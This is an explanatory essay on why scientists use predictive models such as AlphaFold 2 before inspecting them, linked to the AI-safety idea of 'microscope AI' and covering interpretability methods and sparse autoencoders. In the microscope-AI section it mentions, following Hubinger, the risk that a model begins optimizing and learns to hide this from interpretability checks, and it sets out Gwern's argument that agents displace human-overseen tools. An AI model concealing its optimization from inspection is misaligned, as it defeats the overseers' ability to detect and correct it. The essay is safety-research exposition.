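# Why scientists use predictive AI models before studying what the models have learned

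## Predictors, inspection and the idea of microscope AI

Scientists in many fields now use machine-learning models to predict what they would otherwise have to measure or calculate, such as the shape of a protein, tomorrow's weather or a patient's risk of disease. They usually adopt a model once its predictions prove accurate, and study what it has learned later, if at all. Their reasons for working in that order are relevant to microscope AI, a proposal from AI safety research. Under this proposal, people would train a predictive model, look inside it and act on what they learned, instead of building AI that acts for them.

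The best-known case is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered the model in CASP14, a blind test on structures that laboratories had recently solved but not yet disclosed. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

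Biologists adopted it at once. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a public database of predictions in 2021. By November 2025, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used it, according to *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), and more than 200,000 papers had used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now holds over 260 million predicted structures.

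The 2021 paper has a short section on interpreting the network. The main trunk of AlphaFold 2 consists of 48 blocks that process the data one after another. Jumper and colleagues froze the trained trunk and gave each block its own output stage, which turned the block's internal state into a structure. Each prediction passes through the trunk four times, so this gave them 192 snapshots of the developing structure. For one protein, LmrP, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the pieces kept rearranging through many blocks before they settled. The team also trained versions with various components left out, to see how much accuracy each component contributed. These experiments show when a structure takes shape inside the network and which parts of the design matter, but they barely address what the network had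 learned about why proteins fold as they do.

Five years after AlphaFold2 was published, Mehta (2026) still described the source of its accuracy as "largely opaque" in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Two Stages of Folding* that their community had studied folding models "extensively as predictors" but "comparatively little" for what the models had learned about folding.

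### What inspection involves

From here on, "predictor" means a model trained to forecast or fill in data and judged by its accuracy. Inspection means studying a trained model's internals to find out what it has learned. Interpretability is the research field that builds the tools for inspection.

Lu and colleagues' experiments show what inspection can look like in practice. They studied when three folding models determine a protein's local shape: ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They ran a protein containing a hairpin (a strand that doubles back on itself) through the model and saved the internal activity for that stretch. Then they ran a second protein, made of helices, and overwrote the matching stretch of its internal activity with the saved version. They also made swaps in the opposite direction. When they replaced the activity in every block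 of the trunk, about 40 percent of some 10,000 attempts across both directions produced the donor protein's shape in the other protein.

Overwriting a single block was more informative. The models keep one record of the individual amino acids and another of how pairs of them relate. Changing the first record worked only in roughly the first eight blocks, while changing the second began to work around block 25. The group also found a direction in the internal activity that tracks electric charge. When they pushed two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, hairpins formed. Opposite charges on facing strands also help to stabilise hairpins in nature. A structural biologist can recognise this chemistry, but nobody could have told from the predicted structures alone that the models relied on it.

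Mehta used a cruder method. He shrank and slightly blurred the weights of AlphaFold 2, the 93 million numbers set by training, and examined the output. For ubiquitin, a small and thoroughly studied protein, the contacts between its parts broke in the order that decades of folding experiments had established. White noise of the same overall size produced only broken chains. He had to give the model far fewer related protein sequences than usual to make the effect visible, so it is unclear how the weights behave under normal conditions. Still, the model was never trained to predict the order in which contacts break, and this is the kind of knowledge one would hope to find by inspecting it.

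### Microscope AI

The idea of building a predictor solely to inspect it comes from AI safety. In 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary of long conversations with Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that built tools for inspecting neural networks. Hubinger cautions that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah credits the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata and much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

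Olah felt that safety researchers talked a great deal about avoiding a dangerous race, yet seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build agents, AI systems that take actions in the world. His alternative was that a developer could train a predictive model on a large body of data and use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned. People could then use those insights to inform their own actions, while the model itself would never act.

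Olah's illustration is Google Translate. A person who pastes in a sentence gets a translation back and is no wiser about either language. Yet the system must have absorbed an enormous amount about grammar and usage in order to translate at all. A microscope AI would be an interface to that knowledge. The value of Google Translate lies in its output, and the value of a microscope would lie in what people can see inside. In an earlier essay Olah had used a telescope to make the same point: astronomers do learn something about the instrument by looking through it, but they learn far more about the stars. (When Anthropic called its circuit-tracing tools an AI "microscope" in 2025, as in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025), the object under study was the language model itself, which is a different sense of the word.)

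A year later, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a two-step procedure in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. First, developers train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, while using interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimization, meaning it does not search for actions or plans that would best achieve some goal. Then they use the same tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and humans use that understanding to guide their decisions. The 2019 version, by contrast, had allowed an automated step between insight and action.

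The check for optimization is a safety measure, and Hubinger acknowledged its difficulties. A world model that can determine the best action for an agent in a given situation must be running some kind of search, so it may be impossible to separate modelling from optimizing. Even if the two can be separated, the tools must be good enough to tell them apart before a model starts optimizing and learns to hide it.

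He also asked whether anyone would have reason to adopt each proposal, which he judged by two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has training competitiveness if a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build the system in the proposed way without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for.

Training the predictors for microscope AI was clearly affordable, since predictors such as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time, were already a success. The cost of extracting what they had learned was unknown, and Hubinger expected it to depend heavily on how good the tools were. He called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark". Human understanding cannot supply fine motor control, or small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would be too expensive. He thought the prospects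 were better where a few large decisions matter most, as in running a company or directing research, because keeping a human in the loop is cheap there and some customers might even pay extra for it.

### Knowledge extraction is a smaller request

In this strict sense, microscope AI requires the developer to give up an AI that acts in exchange for understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) later applies the term more broadly, to any use of interpretability for discovering knowledge, in which researchers train a network on a data set and inspect it for patterns that nobody had noticed. This broader use doesn't require developers to give up anything, and the model can keep making predictions while researchers study it.

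A better term for this is knowledge extraction, which *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) uses for medical imaging. A hospital may use a model to read scans, and a researcher may use it to learn about the disease. If the model's explanations agree across patients with the same illness, and several independently trained models also agree, the explanations are more likely to reflect the disease than the quirks of one network. *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*, from Georgia Tech's AMIR Lab, similarly proposes repurposing existing biology models as instruments for studying proteins.

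While Mehta was blurring the weights of AlphaFold 2, biologists could still download its predicted structures. Because scientists can do both, knowledge extraction doesn't have to beat prediction. It only has to be worth the effort. If even knowledge extraction is rare, performance competitiveness in Hubinger's sense cannot be the reason. How often scientists inspect their models is therefore weaker evidence for or against microscope AI than it first appears.

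### The turn towards prediction

A count of publications gives the widest view of how scientists' methods have changed. In *From inference to prediction* (2026), Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for 255 machine-learning terms, from "linear regression" to "ChatGPT". They found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 with at least one term in the title or abstract.

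They then labelled techniques by purpose. Inference techniques, such as linear and logistic regression, show researchers how particular variables relate to an outcome. Prediction techniques, such as deep neural networks, reduce error in ways people cannot easily follow. The division goes back to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman described one culture of statisticians who want a transparent model and another who want an accurate one.

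Use of machine learning rose steadily until about 2015 and exponentially after that. Since then, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in all four of the broad domains that Méndez Isla and colleagues compared, while linear and logistic regression have grown at roughly the same rate as the literature or more slowly. The researchers describe the change as clearest in the health and social sciences, where transparency used to be required for credibility. But when they compare the years before and after 2015 directly, the two regressions hold or slightly increase their share in the social sciences, and in economics and business. Across the whole period, logistic regression is still the most common technique, used in 11 percent of the papers, compared with 4 percent for deep learning.

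After 2022 the fastest growth shifted to large language models, most of which belong to outside companies. A radiologist who trains a neural network on her own scans has the weights and can describe the training in a methods section. If she sends prompts to a commercial model instead, she controls only the prompts, and the company holds the weights and the training details. Méndez Isla and colleagues worry mainly about replication, but private weights also prevent outsiders from studying a model's internals.

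These figures don't measure how often researchers inspect their models, because the study labels techniques as prediction or inference regardless of how a paper uses them. A paper that takes a neural network apart to learn how proteins fold would count towards prediction, and a paper that uses logistic regression purely to forecast hospital readmissions would count towards inference. Searching for keywords in titles and abstracts also misses routine work. Researchers may stop mentioning a method there once it becomes ordinary, which could explain some of the apparent decline of regression. The study does show that models which need inspection have spread quickly into fields that used to manage without it.

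### Three explanations and one inequality

People offer three explanations for why scientists so rarely inspect their predictive models, and all three can be true. The competitiveness explanation is that understanding is worth too little compared with the prediction. The tools explanation is that the methods for looking inside models were too weak or required too many resources. The rewards explanation is that predictive results bring scientists publications, career advancement and funding.

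*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* contains an early version of each explanation. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, so he put most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability. He thought a different path might become possible if the tools became significantly better. He also said that academic credit in machine learning goes mostly to papers that set benchmark records. But he was talking about machine-learning researchers and the future of advanced AI. Structural biologists answer to different journals and funders, so applying these explanations to them requires new evidence.

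A little arithmetic helps to keep them apart. The device is this reference's own and comes from none of the works discussed here. Let U be the value of a finding to people who already have the predictions. Let q be the chance that inspection produces such a finding, and C the cost of trying. Finally, let s be the share of the value that reaches the person who does the inspecting, whether as reputation, salary, grants or profit. Inspection pays that person when

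s × q × U > C

If the competitiveness explanation is right, U is low. If the tools explanation is right, q is low or C is high. If the rewards explanation is right, s is low.

Some invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose a finding would be worth 100, the chance of one is 1 in 10, and the attempt requires resources worth 4. The expected value is 10, so the field as a whole should want the work done. But if the inspector receives only 30 percent of the value, she can expect 3 in return for 4, and she will do something else purely because her reward is too small. If better software reduces the resources needed to 2, she will go ahead, even though her share hasn't changed. An observer might then credit only the tools and miss that a larger share of the credit would have worked just as well. If the finding were worth only 20, the expected value would be 2, less than the original 4 required,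 and even an inspector who received all of it would be right to decline.

The chance q can be low because the tools are poor or because the predictor never learned anything worth finding, and better tools help only in the first case. The second seems to have happened with KaiB, a protein that switches between two folds. AlphaFold 2 predicts only one of them, and Mehta's method did not find the other in any of the five trained versions of the model. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that interpretability is about the model and only indirectly about the world, and points out that researchers have trained models that predict planetary orbits accurately without learning Newton's mechanics.

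Most of the cost C comes from people rather than hardware. Mehta, an independent researcher, ran his experiments on two laptop graphics cards. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, few scientists know machine learning, interpretability and the subject well enough to recognise a new pattern on sight.

### Inspecting first and inspecting at all

The inequality leaves out timing. Inspecting a predictor before anyone uses it delays the predictions for everyone waiting for them. If a small group had studied AlphaFold 2 first, biologists would meanwhile have needed months or years of laboratory work for each structure. It is hard to think of a finding about folding that would have justified this delay, especially since such a finding would be almost as useful a year later. Medicine is a partial exception, because finding a fault in a diagnostic model is much more useful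 before the model reaches patients than after.

Sensible people may therefore deploy first even when s × q × U is comfortably above C. Deploying first is compatible with all three explanations and does nothing to tell them apart. (Microscope AI has no such freedom. Its developers must check the model for optimization before they rely on it, and they have nothing to offer anyone until the inspection has produced something, so they would bear the delay in full.)

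Once a predictor is in use, inspecting it delays no one, so if scientists still don't inspect it, the reason must be U, q, C or s. Scientists did inspect protein-folding models, but slowly. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) adds to the 2026 studies by Lu and colleagues and by Mehta. It maps the folding trunk of ESMFold into a circuit of named concepts using sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features. Known biochemistry supports about 73 percent of the links in that circuit. The rest could be errors in the map or undocumented chemistry, a question the field could ask only about five years after the release of AlphaFold 2.

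## The case that understanding cannot compete with prediction

If the competitiveness explanation is right, it would account for the roughly five years that passed before anyone mapped a circuit inside a protein-folding model. Biologists already had the structures, and knowing how a model arrived at them would not have improved the structures.

The arguments from AI safety are mostly about microscope AI, in which a person with understanding would have to compete with an AI that acts. The arguments from statistics and drug discovery are also relevant to knowledge extraction.

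### Why advisers lose to agents

Olah himself expected microscopes to lose to agents. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he mostly agreed with an essay by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, on why AI systems that act tend to displace systems that only advise. But he could imagine the largest coalition of AI developers managing with microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to make agents safe, if interpretability tools became very good and the coalition had a strong lead over the next largest.

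Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the early 2010s, Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI and gives two reasons why people will replace it with an agent.

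One reason is that human oversight slows a system down. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slow steps in a process limit how much anyone gains by speeding up the rest. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, better software can at most double its speed, while a rival system without an overseer doesn't face that limit.

Gwern also points to advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players no longer had to be grandmasters, and they left most of the play to the programs and picked among the suggested moves. From about 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. By the time Gwern wrote, the human players mostly prepared the openings.

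The other reason is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to collect next, and it learns more from a well-chosen data point than from a random one. Similarly, statisticians who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design requires. An agent can also match any tool by declining to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

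A microscope is at a greater disadvantage than Google Maps, because Google Maps at least recommends a route, while someone with a microscope has to find out what the model has learned about roads and then plan the route herself. But speed matters much less in a laboratory than on a trading floor. If a project needs a year of experiments and the researcher spends two weeks studying the model and deciding what to do, removing her would shorten the project by about 4 percent. Chess also has exact rules, so a program can try out a move with very little computation, but nobody can try out a treatment on a patient that way. Gwern's point about learning applies better to science, because choosing the next experiment is a large part of what scientists do.

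### Which decisions need a person

Hubinger's distinction between routine tasks and a few large decisions is also useful for scientific predictors. A technician may know exactly how a robot arm grips a test tube but be unable to correct the grip hundreds of times a second.

A biologist could not think about every structure in the AlphaFold database. At a minute each, for 2,000 hours a year, she would need more than 2,000 years. Microscope AI keeps a person involved by design, so it is less suited to this kind of work than some other safety proposals. In amplification, for example, developers train a model to imitate a person who has AI help, and the model can then do the job without the person.

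Understanding has a better chance of competing with prediction when a decision is rare and expensive, such as which protein a new drug should target. Even then, it is useful only if it changes the decision. It might do so because current predictors can't reliably rank targets by their chance of leading to a working drug. If they could, a company could choose the top-ranked target without needing an explanation.

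Hubinger also mentions that people might get around the human bottleneck by using what they learn from microscope AI to safely build other systems, which would do the fast or repetitive work. A readable program based on knowledge extracted from a predictor would run without human involvement, but it would have to be nearly as accurate as the predictor.

### Accuracy and simplicity

Some phenomena may be too complex for any explanation a person can understand to predict them as well as an AI model does. A protein's shape might depend on thousands of small influences, none of which matters much alone. Any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would leave out most of them, so its predictions would be less accurate. Better interpretability tools wouldn't help, because the complexity would be in the protein itself.

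*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the classic statement of this conflict. Before returning to academia, Breiman worked for thirteen years as a consultant on problems such as forecasting ozone levels and detecting chlorine in chemical compounds. He estimated that 98 percent of statisticians began by assuming a model of how nature produced their data. The other 2 percent, among whom he counted himself, treated nature as a black box and asked only whether their predictions were accurate.

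Breiman gave decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, his own invention, takes a vote among 50 or 100 trees, each grown with some randomness. He gave it an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition test, the forest had an error rate of 3.4 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for a single tree. He called this conflict between interpretability and accuracy the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better.

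Breiman still wanted understanding. His advice was to go for "predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and biologists took up AlphaFold 2 in the same order. One of his examples was a data set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression with all 19 variables misclassified 17.4 percent of them, not much better than the 20.6 percent error from predicting that everybody survives. The random forest misclassified 12.3 percent. To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled one at a time and measured how much the error grew. Two variables stood out, and neither had ranked near the top in the regression. Logistic regression on the better of the two alone had an error of 15.7 percent, lower than with all 19.

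A doctor can easily interpret a model with one variable, but Breiman found that variable only by using a random forest, which is too complex to interpret. The exact figures are weak evidence because there were only 32 deaths and he chose and tested the variable on the same patients. Still, the example shows that we can learn more from an accurate black box than from a transparent model that fits badly.

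Breiman also found that many models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different variables. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. When he trained one small neural network 100 times from random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error, each giving a different picture of the data. Someone who inspects a single network may therefore learn about that network's solution but little about nature.

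Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the same effect to argue that the dilemma usually disappears. If many models fit equally well, some of them are probably simple. She expects this wherever outcomes are noisy, because noise limits how well any model can predict and makes the extra detail in a complicated model hard to learn reliably. She accepts that very large neural networks dominate vision and language, where the input determines the answer, as when a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

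Breiman's figures fit Rudin's account fairly well. The forest had a lower error rate than the single tree on all ten of his data sets, but the proportional improvement was smallest on the two where the forest's error rate was still above 20 percent. On one of these, the diabetes data, the error rate fell only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent. Rudin adds that Breiman's single trees were poor ones because the 1984 algorithm that grew them relied on shortcuts, while modern computers can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

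She had already called the general trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), at least for data that come as a table of meaningful variables. Her main evidence was a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. This process, rather than the choice of algorithm, led to the most accurate models, which were simple.

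Recent tests mostly support Rudin on tabular data, though they also find some drawbacks. Many of them use generalized additive models, which draw a separate curve for each variable and add up the results, so a reader can see from one graph how risk changes with age. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) evaluated a new generation of these models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the result as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. Their own benchmark of 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets included no black boxes, so it can't settle whether the trade-off exists, but it did find that methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

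*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that the additive model was less accurate than the black box. It scored 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the black box, on a measure called AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In 1,000 such pairs, the additive model would rank about 17 more incorrectly. This difference might matter in cancer screening but hardly at all in a study of what causes the cancer.

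The loss can be larger when variables interact, so that the effect of one depends on several others. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do worse in such cases, although they remain competitive on tables of data, especially small ones. Protein folding involves many of these interactions, because the effect of an amino acid depends on which others it ends up touching, and no simple model comes close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. But simple models can compete in other parts of biology. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026), a review of large biological models, cites a study in which a logistic regression with a penalty on complexity rivalled scBERT, a large neural network for labelling cell types.

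Where Rudin's objection holds, a researcher can fit a readable model from the start and has no black box to inspect. If a problem requires a complex model, inspecting it may turn up nothing that a person can use. Inspection should be most useful when a complex model is needed to find a pattern but people can understand the pattern once it is found, as with Breiman's hepatitis patients. The competitiveness explanation depends on few scientific problems being like this, and nobody knows how many are.

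### Progress without understanding

The history of AI gives some reason to think that understanding cannot compete with prediction. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes how general methods using large amounts of computing power repeatedly beat systems that relied on human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers tried to exploit the game's special structure, but the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers stopped searching for edges and cylinders and let networks learn their own features. Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build methods that can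 discover this complexity instead of trying to write it down.

Sutton was writing about what people should build into a system before training, not what they can learn by inspecting it afterwards. His history does not rule out a network learning something simple that human experts had missed. But if what networks learn is usually as intricate as he believes, most of what people find by inspecting them will be intricate too.

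Biology has so far been a less clear case than chess. Cai and colleagues report that larger protein language models, which learn from millions of protein sequences, do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. Models now work better on unfamiliar sequences and species mainly because researchers enriched the inputs. One group added aligned genomes from 100 vertebrates to show which parts of the sequence evolution had conserved, and its model outperformed those given only the sequence. Sutton might answer that human knowledge always helps in the short term, before progress levels off. Nobody can yet tell whether biology is at that early stage or is a real exception.

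In *Drug Discovery may be in the Cold War Era*, Kyunghyun Cho, who helped develop neural machine translation, applies a similar history to medicine. He recalls that early translation systems imitated a theory of how people use language. They parsed the words, built up phrases and sentences, worked out the meaning, then reversed the process in the other language. These systems never spread beyond narrow uses. In the late 1980s, a group at IBM revived the idea of treating a sentence as a corrupted version of a sentence in another language, and estimated the pattern of corruption from data. Modern translation grew out of this statistical approach, although it looks almost nothing like human understanding.

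Cho suspects that drug discovery is still in the equivalent of the earlier period. Researchers try to work out the biology of a disease before they treat it, and understanding the biology may be harder than treating the disease. He proposes an "end-to-end" system that would capture every correlation it could among symptoms, patients, treatments and the scientific literature. Clinical trials and accidental experiments, such as a temporary shortage of a drug, would help separate causal correlations from spurious ones. The system would then suggest treatments, and propose experiments where there was too little evidence.

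He acknowledges that statistical translation needs large amounts of data, picks up spurious correlations and breaks when conditions change. He also accepts that researchers who followed his plan might learn less about biology and human physiology. He would let the study of mechanisms continue in parallel, for the sake of science, but would no longer make drug discovery wait for it. He also acknowledges that much of drug discovery already works by statistics and trial and error, and that people take Tylenol without knowing how it works.

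The comparison with translation is weakest on data. Translated text is abundant, and a reader can usually tell at once whether a translation makes sense, while a drug can take years to fail. Cho knows this, so his plan depends on data from interventions as well as records, but data from interventions are still scarce.

Researchers have tested a small part of the idea by asking models to predict how switching genes off or turning them up affects a cell. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared deliberately simple methods with seven deep-learning models, five of which were foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses). None of the seven did better than the simple methods. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*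 (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods.

Later work has been more mixed. Cai and colleagues explain that common scoring methods mostly reflect broad differences in gene activity that have little to do with the gene researchers changed, so a model can score well by predicting an average response every time. When researchers calibrated the scores against an uninformative average and a positive control, several deep-learning models beat the simple baselines. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that the question is still open.

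These results weaken the assumption that a large predictive model must beat a simple one in drug research. They don't show that understanding would do better, because some of the winning baselines, such as predicting the average of the training data, use no biology. They also leave scientists little reason to inspect a drug-research model that barely outperforms an average.

### Where the predictions run out

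Understanding has most to offer where a predictor is unreliable, and Cai and colleagues list many such cases. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on related protein sequences and largely fails to predict the damage when a single mutation destabilises a structure. Enformer, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA, does well across the genome, but it predicts differences between people poorly and often gets the direction of the effect wrong. A biochemist knows that a charged amino acid in a protein's oily core is likely to destabilise it, and can apply this to a mutation nobody has seen before.

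But she learned it from chemistry and experiments. If a model can't predict what a mutation does, researchers may not be able to find out by inspecting the model. They can still learn why it fails. A researcher who finds that a model depends on related sequences will know to distrust it for a protein with few relatives. This makes the predictor safer to use, but it is less valuable than the new knowledge about the world that microscope AI is meant to provide.

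Biological models also tend to handle interventions poorly, because most learn what tends to occur together and are not directly rewarded for learning what causes what. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a model must identify the change that caused an observed effect, the reverse of the usual task of predicting what follows from changing a gene. Three models built to predict effects performed close to chance on cell lines that were new to them. Drug developers often need to work in this reverse direction, since they know the effect they want and are looking for something that will produce it. A causal account would help them a great deal, but it is doubtful that these models contain one.

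Scientists also use their understanding to choose the next experiment. The competitiveness explanation has better evidence here, because predictions can guide experiments without anyone understanding them. Cai and colleagues describe how researchers used Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, to simulate deleting genes. The simulations identified possible treatment targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and experiments then supported them. Other groups used protein language models to choose antibody mutations that improved binding. None of these researchers needed to know why their model had favoured those candidates. New York's power engineers, by contrast, needed a model they could read, because the problem was in their data and predictions would not have revealed it.

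### What the explanation predicts

If the competitiveness explanation is right, the value of a finding (U in the inequality s × q × U > C) is so low that changes in the other terms hardly matter. Scientists would still rarely inspect their models, even with good tools and fair rewards.

Drug companies are a good test case. A company that studies its own predictive model keeps most of the value of what it learns, so academic credit has little to do with whether it does so. If it has good tools for studying the model and still doesn't use them, it most likely expects to learn nothing worth the effort.

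If understanding cannot compete with prediction, we would expect scientists to inspect models mainly where predictions are unreliable and a few expensive decisions depend on them, and to lose interest as the predictions improve. If they instead start inspecting accurate models soon after the tools for doing so become good and cheap, with no change in how scientists are rewarded, then understanding was worth having all along, and this explanation is wrong for that field.

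## The case that the tools were too immature

In 2021 a biologist could download AlphaFold 2, including its trained weights. According to the tools explanation, she did not study the weights because no method then could turn them into a claim about proteins that she could test in a laboratory. In the inequality s × q × U > C, either her chance of a finding (q) was close to zero or the work (C) would have taken far too long.

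### What the older methods could show

One familiar method, the saliency map, uses colour to show how much a slight change to each part of an input would change a single prediction. On a chest scan, a bright patch over one lung marks the region that most affected the diagnosis. But the map doesn't show whether the model responded to the texture of the tissue, the outline of the lung or a mark left by the scanner. To find a general pattern, a scientist would have to compare maps from many scans and guess what the bright patches had in common. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, add that such maps have known problems of validity.

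Researchers could do something similar with protein models. Many of these use attention, a mechanism that sets how much the processing of one amino acid draws on each of the others. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63 percent of the high-confidence attention links in some parts of the models joined amino acids close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. The models had clearly learned something about structure. But the correlation doesn't prove that they rely on structure to make their predictions, and biologists already knew that contacts between amino acids matter.

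A researcher can use a probe to check whether a model has learned one particular concept. Suppose she wants to know whether AlphaFold 2 has learned which amino acids bind zinc. She collects a thousand that do and a thousand that don't, records the model's internal activity on each, and fits a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new proteins, the model's activity contains information about zinc binding. She still doesn't know whether the model uses that information. She also already had to know about zinc binding to label the examples.

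Beattie and colleagues argue that nearly all the established methods are good for confirming ideas but poor for discovering them. Another technique generates an artificial image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. It needs no labels, but someone then has to interpret a very strange picture.

The strongest version of the tools explanation is that scientists could check whether a predictor had learned ideas they already had, but could not get a list of the ideas it contained. Anyone hoping to learn something new from AlphaFold 2 needed that list.

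### Sparse autoencoders

A network's neurons are the units whose activity makes up its internal state. Listing what each one responds to works badly because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the list of neuron activities, x, into a much longer list of feature activities, z. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

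z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training sets the numbers in W_enc, W_dec, b and b_enc, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The aim is to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activities)

The squared term measures how badly the decoder reconstructs x. The λ term penalizes all feature activity, so the network does best when it reconstructs each input from only a few features.

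Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero and λ be 0.1. On one amino acid, the neurons have activities of 3 and 4. The decoder can rebuild these exactly with A at 3 and B at 4, or with C alone at 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The loss is 0.7 with A and B but only 0.5 with C, so training favours C. On another amino acid, the activities are 3 and 0, and A alone at 3 is enough. The first neuron's activity is 3 on both amino acids, but it comes from C on the first and A on the second.

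The penalty also leads training to push the activity of C slightly below its true value of 5. At 4.95, the error adds 0.0025 to the loss, but the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.495, so the total drops to 0.4975. Many newer versions avoid this by removing the penalty and keeping only the K strongest features for each input.

In practice, training also finds the directions from millions of unlabeled examples, so the researcher doesn't have to say in advance what she is looking for. But she gets a numbered list of features and has to name each one by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share.

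Naming a feature is often easy with text. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) shows a feature that activates on passages about Constantinople, Byzantine art and the Eastern Roman Empire, in English, French and Spanish. Anyone who has heard of the Byzantine Empire can name it. A language model can also suggest the name. Researchers can check the name by having a language model mark which other texts fit it and comparing those marks with the feature's actual activity.

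### Naming a feature in a protein model

A biologist who does the same with a protein model gets strings of letters such as IIHRDLKPEN. A specialist in kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, will probably notice the HRD, three amino acids in the enzyme's active site, but most people won't recognise anything. Even the specialist can only recognise patterns that somebody has already described, and the ELM database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 as of 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

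*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) dealt with this by automatically matching features to a database. Simon and Zou used the smallest version of ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers. Their sparse autoencoders, trained on 5 million protein sequences, expanded the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features. They then compared each feature with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

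The comparison needed an unusual scoring rule. One feature activates on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It activates only inside these domains, but it covers only 1.1 percent of the labelled amino acids, so its standard F1 score (which combines precision with coverage) would be about 0.02 out of 1. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature activated anywhere inside it, which raised the score to 1. They accepted a match when the score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

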